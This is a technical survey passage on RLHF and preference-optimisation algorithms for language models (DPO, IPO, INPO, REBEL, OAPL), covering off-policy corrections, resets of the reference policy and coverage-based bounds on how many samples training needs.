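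Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that online DPO with a fixed reference policy generally does not settle at the equilibrium of the penalised game. With only two responses, it does so exactly when the oracle is indifferent between them. If response 1 wins 70% of the time, the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, and the penalty weight is 1, the equilibrium gives response 1 a probability of 0.55, while online DPO gives it 0.70. Calandriello and colleagues also showed that another loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), does reach the equilibrium when it trains on fresh samples. IPO fits log-probability ratios with a squared error, and its expected gradient is exactly that of a policy playing against itself.

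### What INPO and later methods changed

Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) brought the squared error to training in rounds. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, start from the penalised game, so their target for the next round draws on the current policy and the original reference policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\tau/\eta}\;\pi_t(y)^{1-\tau/\eta}\;\exp\!\big(P(y \succ \pi_t)/\eta\big)$$

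Staying close to $\pi_t$ keeps the updates stable, and staying close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ discourages the policy from exploiting flaws in the judge. Unlike Nash-MD, which samples responses from the mixture, INPO samples them from $\pi_t$.

As in DNO, comparing two responses removes the normalising constant. Write $G(\mu) = \log\big(\mu(y)/\mu(y')\big)$ for how strongly a policy $\mu$ favours $y$ over $y'$. What remains is

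$$h_t(\pi, y, y') = G(\pi) - \frac{\tau}{\eta}\,G(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\eta}\Big)\,G(\pi_t)$$

and at the target this equals the difference in win rates divided by $\eta$. DNO would need an estimate of that difference. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a constant and minimise

$$\Big(h_t(\pi, y_w, y_l) - \frac{1}{2\eta}\Big)^2$$

over pairs of winners and losers.

A constant can stand in for a win rate because the averaging happens during the fit. In the three-response example, response 1 beats a random opponent 64% of the time. The loss pulls it up by $1/(2\eta)$ in those cases and down by the same amount in the other 36%, for a net pull of $0.14/\eta$. Response 2 wins 42% of the time, for a net pull of $-0.08/\eta$. The difference is $0.22/\eta$, which is exactly the difference in win rates divided by $\eta$. A single verdict per pair is therefore enough, with no need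 to estimate each response's win rate. The argument requires both responses to be independent draws from $\pi_t$, so INPO cannot learn from a teacher's responses without changing what it aims at, whereas DNO with soft targets can.

Zhang and colleagues do not quite follow their theory either. They sample eight responses per prompt, run a tournament of eleven comparisons, and train on the best and the worst, which are not independent draws. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with INPO for three rounds, using a preference model as judge. It still performed well, winning 42.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts, after adjustment for length. Iterative DPO reached 28.5% with the same judge.

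Most of INPO's advantage must come from something other than its handling of general preferences. When Zhang and colleagues ran both methods with a Bradley-Terry reward model as judge, which cannot produce cyclic preferences, INPO still led by 37.6% to 28.3%. The advantage may come from the bounded target of the squared loss or the pull towards two policies at once. The penalty towards the original reference policy accounts for little of it, since removing the penalty lowered the score by only one point with the preference model and about two with the reward model.

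Zhang and colleagues prove that, with the penalty, INPO's latest policy approaches the equilibrium at a rate of $1/T$, provided that each update is exact. However, this is the equilibrium of the penalised game, and Liu and colleagues object that it no longer guarantees a win rate of at least 50% against every opponent. If the reference policy favours A in the A, B, C cycle, so will the equilibrium, and a policy that always answers C will beat it more than half the time. Their algorithm, COMAL, solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. The policy never moves further from the unpenalised equilibrium from one repetition to the next, and it converges to that equilibrium, as long as each penalised game is solved exactly and the equilibrium gives some probability to every response the initial model can produce. Theory therefore supports resetting the reference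 policy, which many developers do for convenience, but only once the current game has been solved.

*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) tries to speed up convergence by changing the update rule. Its bound is better than the $1/\sqrt{T}$ of ordinary self-play, but it applies to a game without KL terms, in which the latest policy may still fail to converge. The choice of loss is also unsettled. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) adapted INPO to image generators and returned from the squared error to a logistic loss, as a tractable substitute for the exact win-rate target.

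A more basic limit is that all of these updates learn only from sampled responses. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which the number of samples INPO needs grows exponentially as the KL penalty shrinks, even though INPO draws new samples from its latest policy in every round.

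## Theory: what stale data do to each kind of update

Every update described so far uses sampled responses, and within a round the policy keeps changing while the samples stay the same. The stale samples cause different problems for policy gradients and regression losses.

### A policy gradient on old responses

On fresh samples, the policy gradient is

$$\nabla J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(r(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

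where $J$ is the average reward and $b$ the baseline. Any baseline that depends only on the prompt gives the same average and changes only the noise. Now let $\mu$ be an earlier version of the policy, and average the same expression over its responses. The result is no longer the gradient of $J$. It is the gradient of a weighted imitation objective, under which the policy copies each old response to the extent that it scored above the baseline, and avoids it to the extent that it scored below.

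Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The old policy mostly gave a middling answer or a bad one, and the current policy has learned to avoid the bad one. The last two columns show how each gradient changes a response's logit, the number that the softmax function turns into a probability. The baseline is the average reward of whichever policy generated the samples.

| Response | Reward | Old probability | Current probability | Stale gradient | Fresh gradient |
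|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.60 | +0.036 | +0.126 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.38 | +0.101 | −0.110 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.02 | −0.138 | −0.016 |

The current policy's average reward is 0.79, so response 2 is now below average and the fresh gradient lowers it. The old policy's average was only 0.275, so the stale gradient raises response 2, and by nearly three times as much as response 1, which the old policy seldom produced. A small step along the stale gradient therefore lowers the current policy's average reward. Changing the baseline from 0.275 to 0.79 would be enough to make a small step based on the same old samples raise it instead. With stale data, the baseline affects the direction of the update as well as its noise.

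### What importance weights cost

The standard correction is to multiply each old response's contribution by its importance weight, $w(y) = \pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$. In the example, the weights are 12, 0.84 and 0.04, and the weighted average over old samples exactly equals the fresh gradient.

The price is variance. Response 1 makes up a twentieth of the old sample but carries 60% of the total weight, so the estimate depends on how often it happened to turn up. The usual measure of the damage is the effective sample size:

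$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \;\approx\; \frac{N}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]}$$

*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) explains that the variance of the weighted gradient shrinks as if the batch had this effective size. In the example, the squared weight averages 7.5, so 1,000 old responses reduce the variance about as much as 133 fresh ones.

This problem is far worse for language models, because the weight of a response is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens. Suppose each token's squared ratio averages 1.01, regardless of the preceding tokens. Token probabilities have then typically changed by about 10%, which is a modest drift. Over 1,000 tokens, the squared weight averages $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, so it takes about that many old responses to match one fresh one. If the logarithms of the ratios are roughly normal, the median weight is about 0.007,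 and nearly all the total weight belongs to responses so rare that most batches contain none of them.

The result depends heavily on the size of the drift. If token probabilities have typically changed by only 1%, the mean squared weight is 1.1 over 1,000 tokens and about 5 over 16,000. Exact weighting can therefore work for short answers and very recent samples, but *VESPO* (2026) calls it impractical in general because the variance grows exponentially with length.

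Practical methods shrink the weights and accept some bias. PPO applies a clipped ratio to each token separately, which corrects for the choice of that token but ignores how likely the current policy was to write the text before it. GSPO uses the geometric mean of a response's token ratios. Two responses with the same average drift per token then get the same weight even if one is ten times as long, although their true weights may differ enormously. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1, choosing for each prompt the largest power that keeps the effective sample size above a set fraction of the actual sample size. A power of 0.5 would cut the 21,000 above to about 12, again assuming normal log-ratios. The tempered weights are exact for a policy partway between the old and the current one, so the bias is easy to interpret.

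Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, also point out that clipping does nothing on the first update, when every ratio is 1. If that update is too large, the clipped objective stops pushing the affected tokens further but does not bring them back. They also note that some staleness remains at a synchronisation interval of 1, because developers usually generate text with one program and compute updates with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same text even with identical weights.

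### Two ways to keep the optimum in place

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, asked which updates on old data at least leave the best policy alone. They considered updates of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,\omega(y)\,\big(R(y) - b(x)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\omega$ is any weighting of whole responses, and $R$ is either the plain reward or the reward minus the KL penalty term, $r(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. They call an update consistent if the optimal policy is a stationary point, meaning that the average update there is zero.

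Without a KL penalty, only the full importance weights will do, up to a constant for each prompt. The optimal policy gives all its probability to the best responses, but the old data still contain worse ones, whose rewards differ from the baseline. These keep moving the policy unless their weight is zero. With a KL penalty there is one alternative. The update needs no weights if, at the optimum, the baseline equals the optimal soft value:

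$$V^*(x) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\big]$$

This is $\beta \log Z(x)$, the constant that appeared when DPO rearranged the exact solution. That rearrangement also shows why the alternative works. At the optimum,

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = V^*(x)$$

for every response the reference policy can produce. All of them earn the same reward after the penalty, so every advantage is zero. An average of zeros is zero no matter which policy wrote the samples. In the example, take the old policy as the reference and set $\beta = 0.5$. The optimal probabilities are then 0.18, 0.58 and 0.24, and each response earns 0.37 after the penalty. Response 1 gives up 0.63 of its reward because its probability has risen so much, while response 3 gains 0.37 because its probability has fallen.

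$V^*$ need not be known in advance. At the optimum, all responses to the same prompt have equal penalised reward, so the average over a group of them is the right baseline to subtract. GRPO uses a similar group average, but the usual version also divides by the standard deviation, clips the ratios and adds the KL penalty to the loss separately. The result therefore supports a method related to GRPO more than it supports the usual version.

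Cao and colleagues then show that this unweighted update is gradient descent on the variance of the penalised reward within each prompt, up to a constant factor. The policy improves as its penalised rewards become more equal. This looks a lot like regression, and it is. The average squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance, so one can equally well take pairs of responses and minimise

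$$\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]\Big)^2$$

This fits differences in implicit reward to differences in reward. A policy gradient is therefore a regression method when the penalty is inside the reward, the baseline is the group average, and the updates use a fixed batch without importance weights.

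Consistency is much weaker than convergence. A consistent update will not push the policy away from the optimum on average, but it may never bring the policy there. For a toy policy with a separate logit for each response, the variance is a quadratic function of the logits, so gradient descent reaches the optimum if the data include every response. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks. The argument also requires each token to lead to a known next state, which is true of plain text generation but not when a model calls tools whose results vary.

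The data must also cover a wide enough range of responses, because a policy can equalise the penalised rewards of the sampled responses and still behave badly on others. Cao and colleagues' bound on the error therefore requires the old data to cover every policy the model could represent, and measures coverage by chi-squared divergence. For whole responses, this divergence is the average squared importance weight minus one, which would be about 21,000 with the drift described above. The same quantity ruined importance weighting, but it does less harm in the bound because a bound describes the worst case, whereas the variance of the weights affects every update.

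A slightly lower baseline relaxes the requirement, so the data only have to cover the policy one hopes to match. It does this by pulling the policy towards imitating the sampled responses, which keeps the policy where it has data. The optimum is no longer exactly stationary, but the baseline needs to be lowered less as the dataset grows.

### The loss functions of REBEL and OAPL

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) derived the same squared loss two years earlier in *REBEL*, starting from regression. They wanted an algorithm simpler than PPO, with no value model or clipping. REBEL's target in each round is the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty for leaving the current policy $\pi_t$. As in DPO and DNO, comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels the normalising constant in the exact solution. REBEL turns what remains into the squared loss above, with $\pi_t$ as the reference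 policy. One response in each pair comes from $\pi_t$, and the other can come from either $\pi_t$ or an existing dataset.

Gao and colleagues also connect REBEL to older policy gradient methods. Replacing the log-ratios with their linear approximation around $\pi_t$ and solving the least-squares problem once gives the natural policy gradient, which measures step size by how much the policy's distribution changes rather than by how far the weights move. Each response's reward in a pair then serves as the baseline for the other. Their guarantee assumes only that the regression predicts well on pairs like those in the training data, but the error relative to a comparison policy also grows with the largest ratio between that policy's probabilities and those of the data.

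OAPL, the method of Ritter and colleagues, estimates the awkward constant instead of cancelling it. The soft value is an average over the reference policy's responses, so if the reference is the policy that generated the data, a group of $G$ sampled responses provides an estimate:

$$\hat V(x) = \beta \log \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \exp\big(r(x,y_i)/\beta\big)$$

OAPL then minimises

$$\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\mu(y_i \mid x)} - \big[r(x,y_i) - \hat V(x)\big]\Big)^2$$

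over single responses, where $\mu$ is the copy of the model that wrote them. If four responses score 1, 1, 0 and 0 and $\beta = 1$, the estimate is 0.62, and the targets are 0.38 for the successes and −0.62 for the failures. As $\beta$ grows the estimate approaches the group's average score, and as $\beta$ shrinks it approaches the best score. After a fixed number of updates, OAPL copies the trained weights to the generating model and discards the old data, so that each estimate of $V^*$ comes from a single policy. Ritter and colleagues report stable training with lags of around 400 updates.

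The squared losses contain the logarithm of the importance weight, whereas a weighted policy gradient contains the weight itself. This matters for long responses. With the same drift as before, the logarithms of 1,000 token ratios have a sum with a standard deviation of about 3, while the squared weight averages 21,000. A stale response can therefore produce a large residual in a squared loss, but it usually will not dominate the batch.

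If the model can represent the exact target and $\hat V$ is exact, the target policy has zero loss on every response. The minimum is then the same whichever policy generated the responses, as long as the sample covers the responses that matter. Real runs meet these conditions only roughly. Ritter and colleagues use one value of $\beta$ to estimate $V^*$ and another in the loss, trying 1 and 5 for the first and 0.01 and 0.001 for the second. With values of 1 and 0.01 and half the responses correct, zero loss would require every correct response to become $e^{38}$ times as likely, which is impossible because correct responses already have half the probability. The learning rate and the number of updates must be limiting the change, as they did in the DNO experiments.

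When a model cannot represent the target exactly, the data distribution determines which errors count most. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses in which changing only how often each pair appears can make DPO move towards the better policy, towards a worse one, or not at all. Even a fully flexible model has a similar problem when no single score can explain the preferences. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies IPO, the squared loss on verdicts. IPO's optimal policy depends on each response's win rate against the policy that generated the data, so stale samples change the target. In one example from the paper, one response beats all the others, yet IPO can rank it anywhere except last, depending on the sampling policy.

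### What each loss needs as a label

The cross-entropy loss used in DPO needs only a label for which of two responses is better. If the oracle prefers the first with probability $p$, the loss is lowest when the difference in implicit reward equals the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examines this target in detail. The Bradley-Terry model assumes some randomness in the labels, and the loss averages it out, but this takes many labels. If the true reward gap is 1, 100 labels determine it only to within about 0.23. Careless mistakes also shrink the fitted gap. If an extra 10% of labels are flipped at random, it falls from 1 to about 0.78, though its sign stays correct.

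REBEL needs a numerical score for each response, so a single pair gives the whole reward gap between its two responses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes learning from reward differences as noiseless. Random errors in the scores average out, because squared error fits the mean. But a systematic error in the reward model passes into the policy, and more data will not remove it. The scores usually come from a reward model trained on verdicts, so noise in the verdicts enters at this earlier stage, where one set of comparisons can serve many rounds.

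This advantage comes more from the label than from the squared loss. Cross-entropy can also use scores, with $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$ as a soft target, and Kim and colleagues use such a version in rounds. IPO and INPO apply a squared loss to plain verdicts. They recover differences in win rate, which are bounded, so fitting unanimous verdicts cannot require an infinite change in the policy, whereas under cross-entropy it can.

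OAPL needs scores for a whole group of responses. As in REBEL, only the differences between scores matter, since adding a constant to every score raises $\hat V$ by the same amount and leaves the targets unchanged. But a scoring mistake can do more harm than in REBEL, because an error in one score changes the targets for the entire group. With $\beta = 0.1$, wrongly scoring one of eight failures as a success raises $\hat V$ from 0 to 0.79.

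### Resetting the reference policy

REBEL and OAPL both replace the reference policy as training goes on. Suppose the reward is fixed and each round reaches its exact target. The first round multiplies the original probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, the second multiplies the result by the same factor again, and after $K$ rounds

$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(K\, r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

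where $\pi_0$ is the model before preference training. The reward now has $K$ times the weight. Five rounds with $\beta = 0.5$ therefore tilt the policy exactly as far as one round with $\beta = 0.1$.

Each round's penalty keeps the policy near the previous one, but nothing keeps it near where it started. Kim and colleagues consider this a flaw in REBEL because the policy ends up giving only the highest-scoring response and no longer matches the preferences it was meant to learn. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) derives the same linear growth for image generators and links it to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) notes that errors also carry over, since a policy distorted by noisy preferences in one round becomes the reference for the next and can amplify the problem.

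Kim and colleagues give two remedies. The simpler one keeps $\pi_0$ as the reference in the loss and refreshes only the policy that writes the responses. Every round then has the same target, $\pi_0 \exp(r/\beta)$ after normalisation, and later rounds approach it with more relevant data. The other remedy keeps resetting the reference but calibrates the reward:

$$\hat r_k(x,y) = r(x,y) - \gamma_c \log \frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

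The correction subtracts what the policy has already gained. With $\gamma_c = \beta$, it cancels the change in reference policy, and the target is the same as under the first remedy. With a smaller positive $\gamma_c$ and constant $\beta$, the policy converges to one proportional to $\pi_0 \exp(r/\gamma_c)$ if each round is solved exactly. The calibration coefficient $\gamma_c$ then determines how far the final policy is from the original, while $\beta$ affects only how fast it gets there. In Kim and colleagues' test with $\gamma_c = 0.0003$, the calibrated version kept improving over five rounds, while plain REBEL got slightly worse after the third.

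A geometric mixture of the two references also limits the compounding. If the latest policy has weight $\alpha$ in the mixture and the original has $1-\alpha$, the reward's weight can grow by at most a factor of $1/(1-\alpha)$, or 10 when $\alpha = 0.9$. Chen and colleagues found that the policy also became more concentrated under IPO as $\alpha$ rose. They simulated the update on thousands of sets of four responses, with preferences constructed from human ratings, but did not train language models this way.

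Compounding is a problem only if the aim is to match a particular distribution. When a reliable checker can tell right answers from wrong ones, developers may just want the highest reward, and resetting the reference achieves that without a tiny $\beta$. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, argue that this is also easier than keeping the reference fixed. With a fixed reference, training can get close to the maximum reward only if the penalty is weak. But a policy gradient with a weak penalty can lose the best responses during training, even if its gradients are exact and its samples always fresh.

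Suppose, for example, that the three responses from the start of the section have probabilities of 0.01, 0.70 and 0.29. The average reward is 0.36, so both the best response and the middling one are above average. But the gradient raises the middling one's logit about fifteen times as much, because that response is far more common. The best response's probability therefore falls below 0.01, even though the average reward rises. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the initial model needs at most six attempts on average to produce the best response, yet the number of updates plain policy gradients need grows exponentially as the target accuracy tightens. Adding a fixed KL penalty doesn't prevent this. An exact KL-penalised step multiplies each probability by a factor that depends only on the reward, so the best response always gains, rising from 0.01 to 0.018 in this example with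 $\beta = 1$.

Resetting the reference allows a strong penalty in every round, which makes each round's problem easier to solve, while the gains accumulate across rounds. Huang and colleagues prove that on-policy versions of REBEL, and versions of PPO and GRPO with an explicit KL penalty and reference resets, avoid the exponential slowdown. The proof assumes that only the weights on fixed features change and that those features determine the reward. It also requires each round to end close to its target, so the guarantee doesn't cover a reset after a poor round.

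Resets help most when good responses are rare but possible. According to *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026), repeated rounds amplify the initial policy's chance of producing a good response, but cannot raise it if it is zero. If that chance is 1%, the reward is 1 for good responses and 0 for others, and $\beta = 1$, five exact rounds raise it to 60%. Refreshing only the samples and keeping the original reference would leave the target at 2.7% after any number of rounds. Ritter and colleagues deliberately accept the stronger tilt towards high-reward responses. Their only goal is a higher reward, so OAPL has no penalty for moving away from the original model.

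## Theory: how many samples and how many rounds are needed

The rarer good responses are at the start, the more samples training needs. Theorists measure this effect by coverage. It applies to every sample an offline learner uses. For a learner that works in rounds, it may be mostly limited to the early rounds, because the policy that writes the later responses has already moved towards the target.

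### Coverage

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The starting policy produces A 1% of the time, and the target policy would produce it 50% of the time. To learn how strongly the oracle prefers one response to the other, a learner needs pairs that contain both. Two draws from the starting policy give such a pair 2% of the time, compared with 50% for the target policy. Getting the same information from the starting policy therefore takes about 25 times as many comparisons, and its coverage coefficient is 25. A higher coefficient means poorer coverage, and a policy whose samples are as informative as the target's has a coefficient of 1.

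For the general case, Kim and colleagues describe each prompt and response by a list of $d$ numerical features, $\phi(x,y)$, and measure how much these vary among a policy's responses to the same prompt:

$$\mathbb{V}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(\phi(x,y) - \bar\phi_\pi(x)\big)\big(\phi(x,y) - \bar\phi_\pi(x)\big)^{\top}\Big]$$

Here $\bar\phi_\pi(x)$ is the average feature list of the policy's responses to $x$. The coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$ for the target $\pi^*$ is the smallest $C$ such that

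$$v^\top\, \mathbb{V}(\pi^*)\, v \;\le\; C\; v^\top\, \mathbb{V}(\pi)\, v \qquad \text{for every direction } v.$$

In other words, the variance of any combination of features is at most $C$ times as large under the target as under the policy that writes the samples. In the example, the only feature is whether the response is A. Its variance is 0.25 under the target and 0.0099 under the starting policy, so the ratio is again about 25.

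The coefficient never exceeds the largest ratio of the target's probability to the sampling policy's, which is 50 in the example. It can be far smaller when many responses share features. A policy that has never generated a particular polite refusal can still cover it well if it has generated many similar ones.

Coverage also improves long before a policy gets close to the target. If the policy in the example wrote A 12% of the time, its coverage coefficient would be 2.4, and at 27% it would be 1.3.

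### Offline samples against samples in rounds

Kim et al. (ICML 2026) analyze how coverage changes from round to round. DNO's finite-sample bound includes a coverage term for each round but does not predict how that term will change.

Kim and colleagues consider policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\theta^\top \phi(x,y)\big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and no feature list is longer than 1. Learning then means finding the target's parameters $\theta^*$, which lie within a radius $R$ of the starting point. The error is the distance between the learned parameters and $\theta^*$, and its square is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the two policies. An error of 0.1 therefore keeps the divergence below 0.01. Write $C(r)$ for the worst coverage coefficient of any policy within distance $r$ of the target. Moving the parameters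 by $r$ changes the odds between two responses by a factor of at most $e^{2r}$, and $C(r)$ cannot exceed that factor either.

Their lower bound applies to any learner that sees only verdicts on pairs from the starting policy, whatever loss it uses. With $n$ comparisons and unfavourable preferences, leaving out constants and the number of features,

$$\text{offline error} \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{C(R)/n}$$

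Kim and colleagues prove this by constructing a family of nearly uniform targets and a starting policy that rarely generates some responses. The learner has to use the few informative pairs it receives to distinguish the targets. Later comparisons are no more informative than earlier ones, and halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

The upper bound concerns DPO in rounds. Each round samples $n$ pairs from the latest policy, has the oracle label them, discards all earlier pairs and minimises the DPO loss, with $\pi_0$ as the reference policy throughout. If the error before a round is at most $r_k$, then afterwards it is, with high probability and up to constants and logarithms, at most

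$$r_{k+1} = R\,\sqrt{C(r_k)/n}$$

The formula uses the coverage of the policy that wrote this round's responses, whereas the offline bound always uses the coverage of the starting policy. When a round reduces the error, the resulting policy has better coverage, so the next batch of the same size reduces the error further. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

With $R = 3$ and the worst possible coverage, $C(r) = e^{2r}$, rounds of 900 comparisons go as follows.

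| Round | Error bound before | Coverage coefficient | Error bound after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 403 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4.4 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.12 |

The first round removes only a third of the error, but it cuts the coverage coefficient by a factor of seven. By the fourth round, coverage is nearly perfect, and the remaining error comes from sampling noise in the 900 verdicts.

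Kim and colleagues sum this up in two totals. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, an offline learner needs at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, with $C$ the starting policy's coefficient. DPO in rounds needs at most about

$$\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

With a coefficient of 400, a radius of 3 and a target error of 0.1, the offline total is 40,000 comparisons. For training in rounds, the first term is 900 and the second is $400 \times 3.4 = 1{,}360$, so about 1,400 comparisons over three or four rounds are enough. In the second total, the coefficient is no longer multiplied by $1/\varepsilon^2$, but it still appears because the first round has to sample from the starting policy.

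The figure of 1,400 is a little too low because it omits a logarithmic factor on the first term. The four equal rounds in the table add up to 3,600, which is still less than a tenth of the offline total.

The omitted constants are much larger. With ten features, a coefficient of 400 and $\beta R = 1$, the theorem as written requires more than 100 million comparisons per round, so it is unsuitable for choosing a batch size. It is useful for seeing how the requirements grow, but the advantage of using more rounds depends on poor coverage at the start. If the coefficient were below $R^2$, or 9 in this example, the two formulas would show no saving from rounds.

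### When a batch is too small

In the formula for one round, the error shrinks only if $n$ exceeds $C(R)$. With 300 comparisons instead of 900, the bound after the first round is 3.5, which is worse than the starting value of 3. Repeating the round does not help, because the next round starts from the larger error. The theorem therefore guarantees improvement only if the batch size exceeds a threshold roughly proportional to the starting policy's coverage coefficient.

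A batch below the threshold may still work, but the two-response example shows what can go wrong. With 20 comparisons from a policy that writes A 1% of the time, there is a 67% chance that no pair contains both responses, in which case the learner gets no information from the oracle's verdicts. There is a 27% chance of exactly one such pair. Suppose the oracle prefers A with probability 71%, as the target implies when $\beta = 0.2$, and the learner may move its parameter by at most 5 either way. With only one informative verdict, no finite parameter value fits best, so the parameter moves to its limit. If A wins, the policy ends up writing A 60% of the time, which is close to the target by luck. If B wins, A's probability drops to about 1 in 15,000 and the coverage coefficient rises from 25 to about 3,700. The next 20 comparisons will then almost certainly not contain A, so the mistake will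 persist.

Part of this fragility arises because the analysed algorithm fits each round from scratch, using only that round's comparisons. A developer who kept the old comparisons could accumulate enough information over several small rounds, but this theorem does not cover that procedure.

A fixed number of comparisons is better divided unequally, with larger batches in the early and late rounds than in the middle ones. By the one-round formula, with the same worst-case coverage, reducing the error from 3 to 1.5 takes about 1,600 comparisons, from 1 to 0.5 about 270, and from 0.2 to 0.1 about 1,300. Early on, most pairs carry little information. Later the pairs are informative, but small differences are hard to measure from yes-or-no verdicts. The middle rounds need fewer comparisons because neither problem is severe there.

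Kim and colleagues turn this into a schedule with a large first batch, geometrically shrinking batches after it, and a large final batch. The total number of samples is on the order of the first batch plus the last. In the example these are about 400 and 900, so the schedule comes close to the 1,400 that equal batches missed. The number of rounds no longer depends on the desired accuracy, because higher accuracy only requires a larger final batch. The result requires coverage to worsen faster than the square of the distance from the target, as $e^{2r}$ does at large distances.

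### Getting down to two rounds

If the early rounds need many samples because of poor coverage, one could add responses that the policy seldom writes. Kim and colleagues design a fixed sampler to do this. It is based on optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics that selects measurements to make the least certain prediction as certain as possible. In the two-response example, the sampler draws A and B equally often, so half of its pairs contain both, however rarely the policy writes A.

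Each round then takes half its samples from the current policy and half from the design. The designed half of the first round ensures that the resulting policy covers the target reasonably well. The second round samples from that policy, which makes the final estimate accurate on the kinds of responses the target gives. Two rounds of about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons are enough, regardless of the coverage coefficient. This is a large gain when the target is far away, because the coefficient can reach $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, at a radius of 10. This total is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the error here gives less weight to features that hardly vary under the target.

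The designer can compute the whole sampler before training, unlike in methods that choose which responses to compare as they learn. But this requires solving a separate problem for each prompt over every possible response, which is feasible only when the list of responses is short. A language model has too many possible responses, so for it the sampler is at best a guide to what a good dataset would contain.

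Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, had already reached two rounds without a designed sampler. The learner collects comparisons from the starting policy, fits a reward model, and computes the best KL-penalised policy for it. It then collects a second batch from that policy, refits the reward model to both batches and computes the final policy. Up to constants and logarithms, the two batches need

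$$m \approx \frac{D^2}{\beta^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad n \approx \frac{1}{\beta\,\varepsilon}$$

comparisons. $D^2$ is a coverage coefficient for rewards. It compares how much two candidate reward functions can disagree about any single response with how much they disagree, on average, about the starting policy's responses. Here $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall in the KL-penalised objective, which equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the best policy.

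The first batch only has to estimate every reward to within about $\beta$. A policy's log-probabilities depend on the reward divided by $\beta$, so errors of that size change its probabilities by at most a constant factor. The intermediate policy is therefore good enough to generate the second batch, which provides the additional accuracy needed for the final policy.

Here coverage adds to the number of comparisons needed instead of multiplying it. With $\beta = 0.1$, $D^2 = 400$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the two batches are 40,000 and 10,000 comparisons. For a different coverage coefficient, based on ratios of probabilities, Zhao and colleagues could prove only a bound in which coverage multiplies the second term. A coefficient of 400 would then raise that term from 10,000 to 4 million comparisons. All of these figures leave out a factor of $e^B$, where $B$ is the range of the rewards,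 so the theory is useful only when that range is small.

The two rounds in this scheme are rounds of labelling. The final policy can come from any method that solves the KL-penalised objective, including a policy gradient method that samples new responses at every step. The theorem therefore supports collecting labels infrequently, but it is not evidence for one kind of loss over the other.

### What the assumptions leave open

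The 2026 separation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. If preferences are cyclic, there may be no single $\theta^*$ for the rounds to approach. The separation also assumes an exact oracle, whose verdicts follow the true preference probabilities. A judge model that overrates long answers violates this assumption, and good coverage then only helps the policy learn the judge's bias faster.

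The linear form of the policy is a stronger restriction, because training changes only the weights on fixed features, whereas fine-tuning a neural network changes the features too. The bound also gets worse as the variation in any combination of features across the target's responses shrinks. These features hardly vary if the target nearly always gives the same answer, so the theorem fits open-ended tasks better than problems with one right answer.

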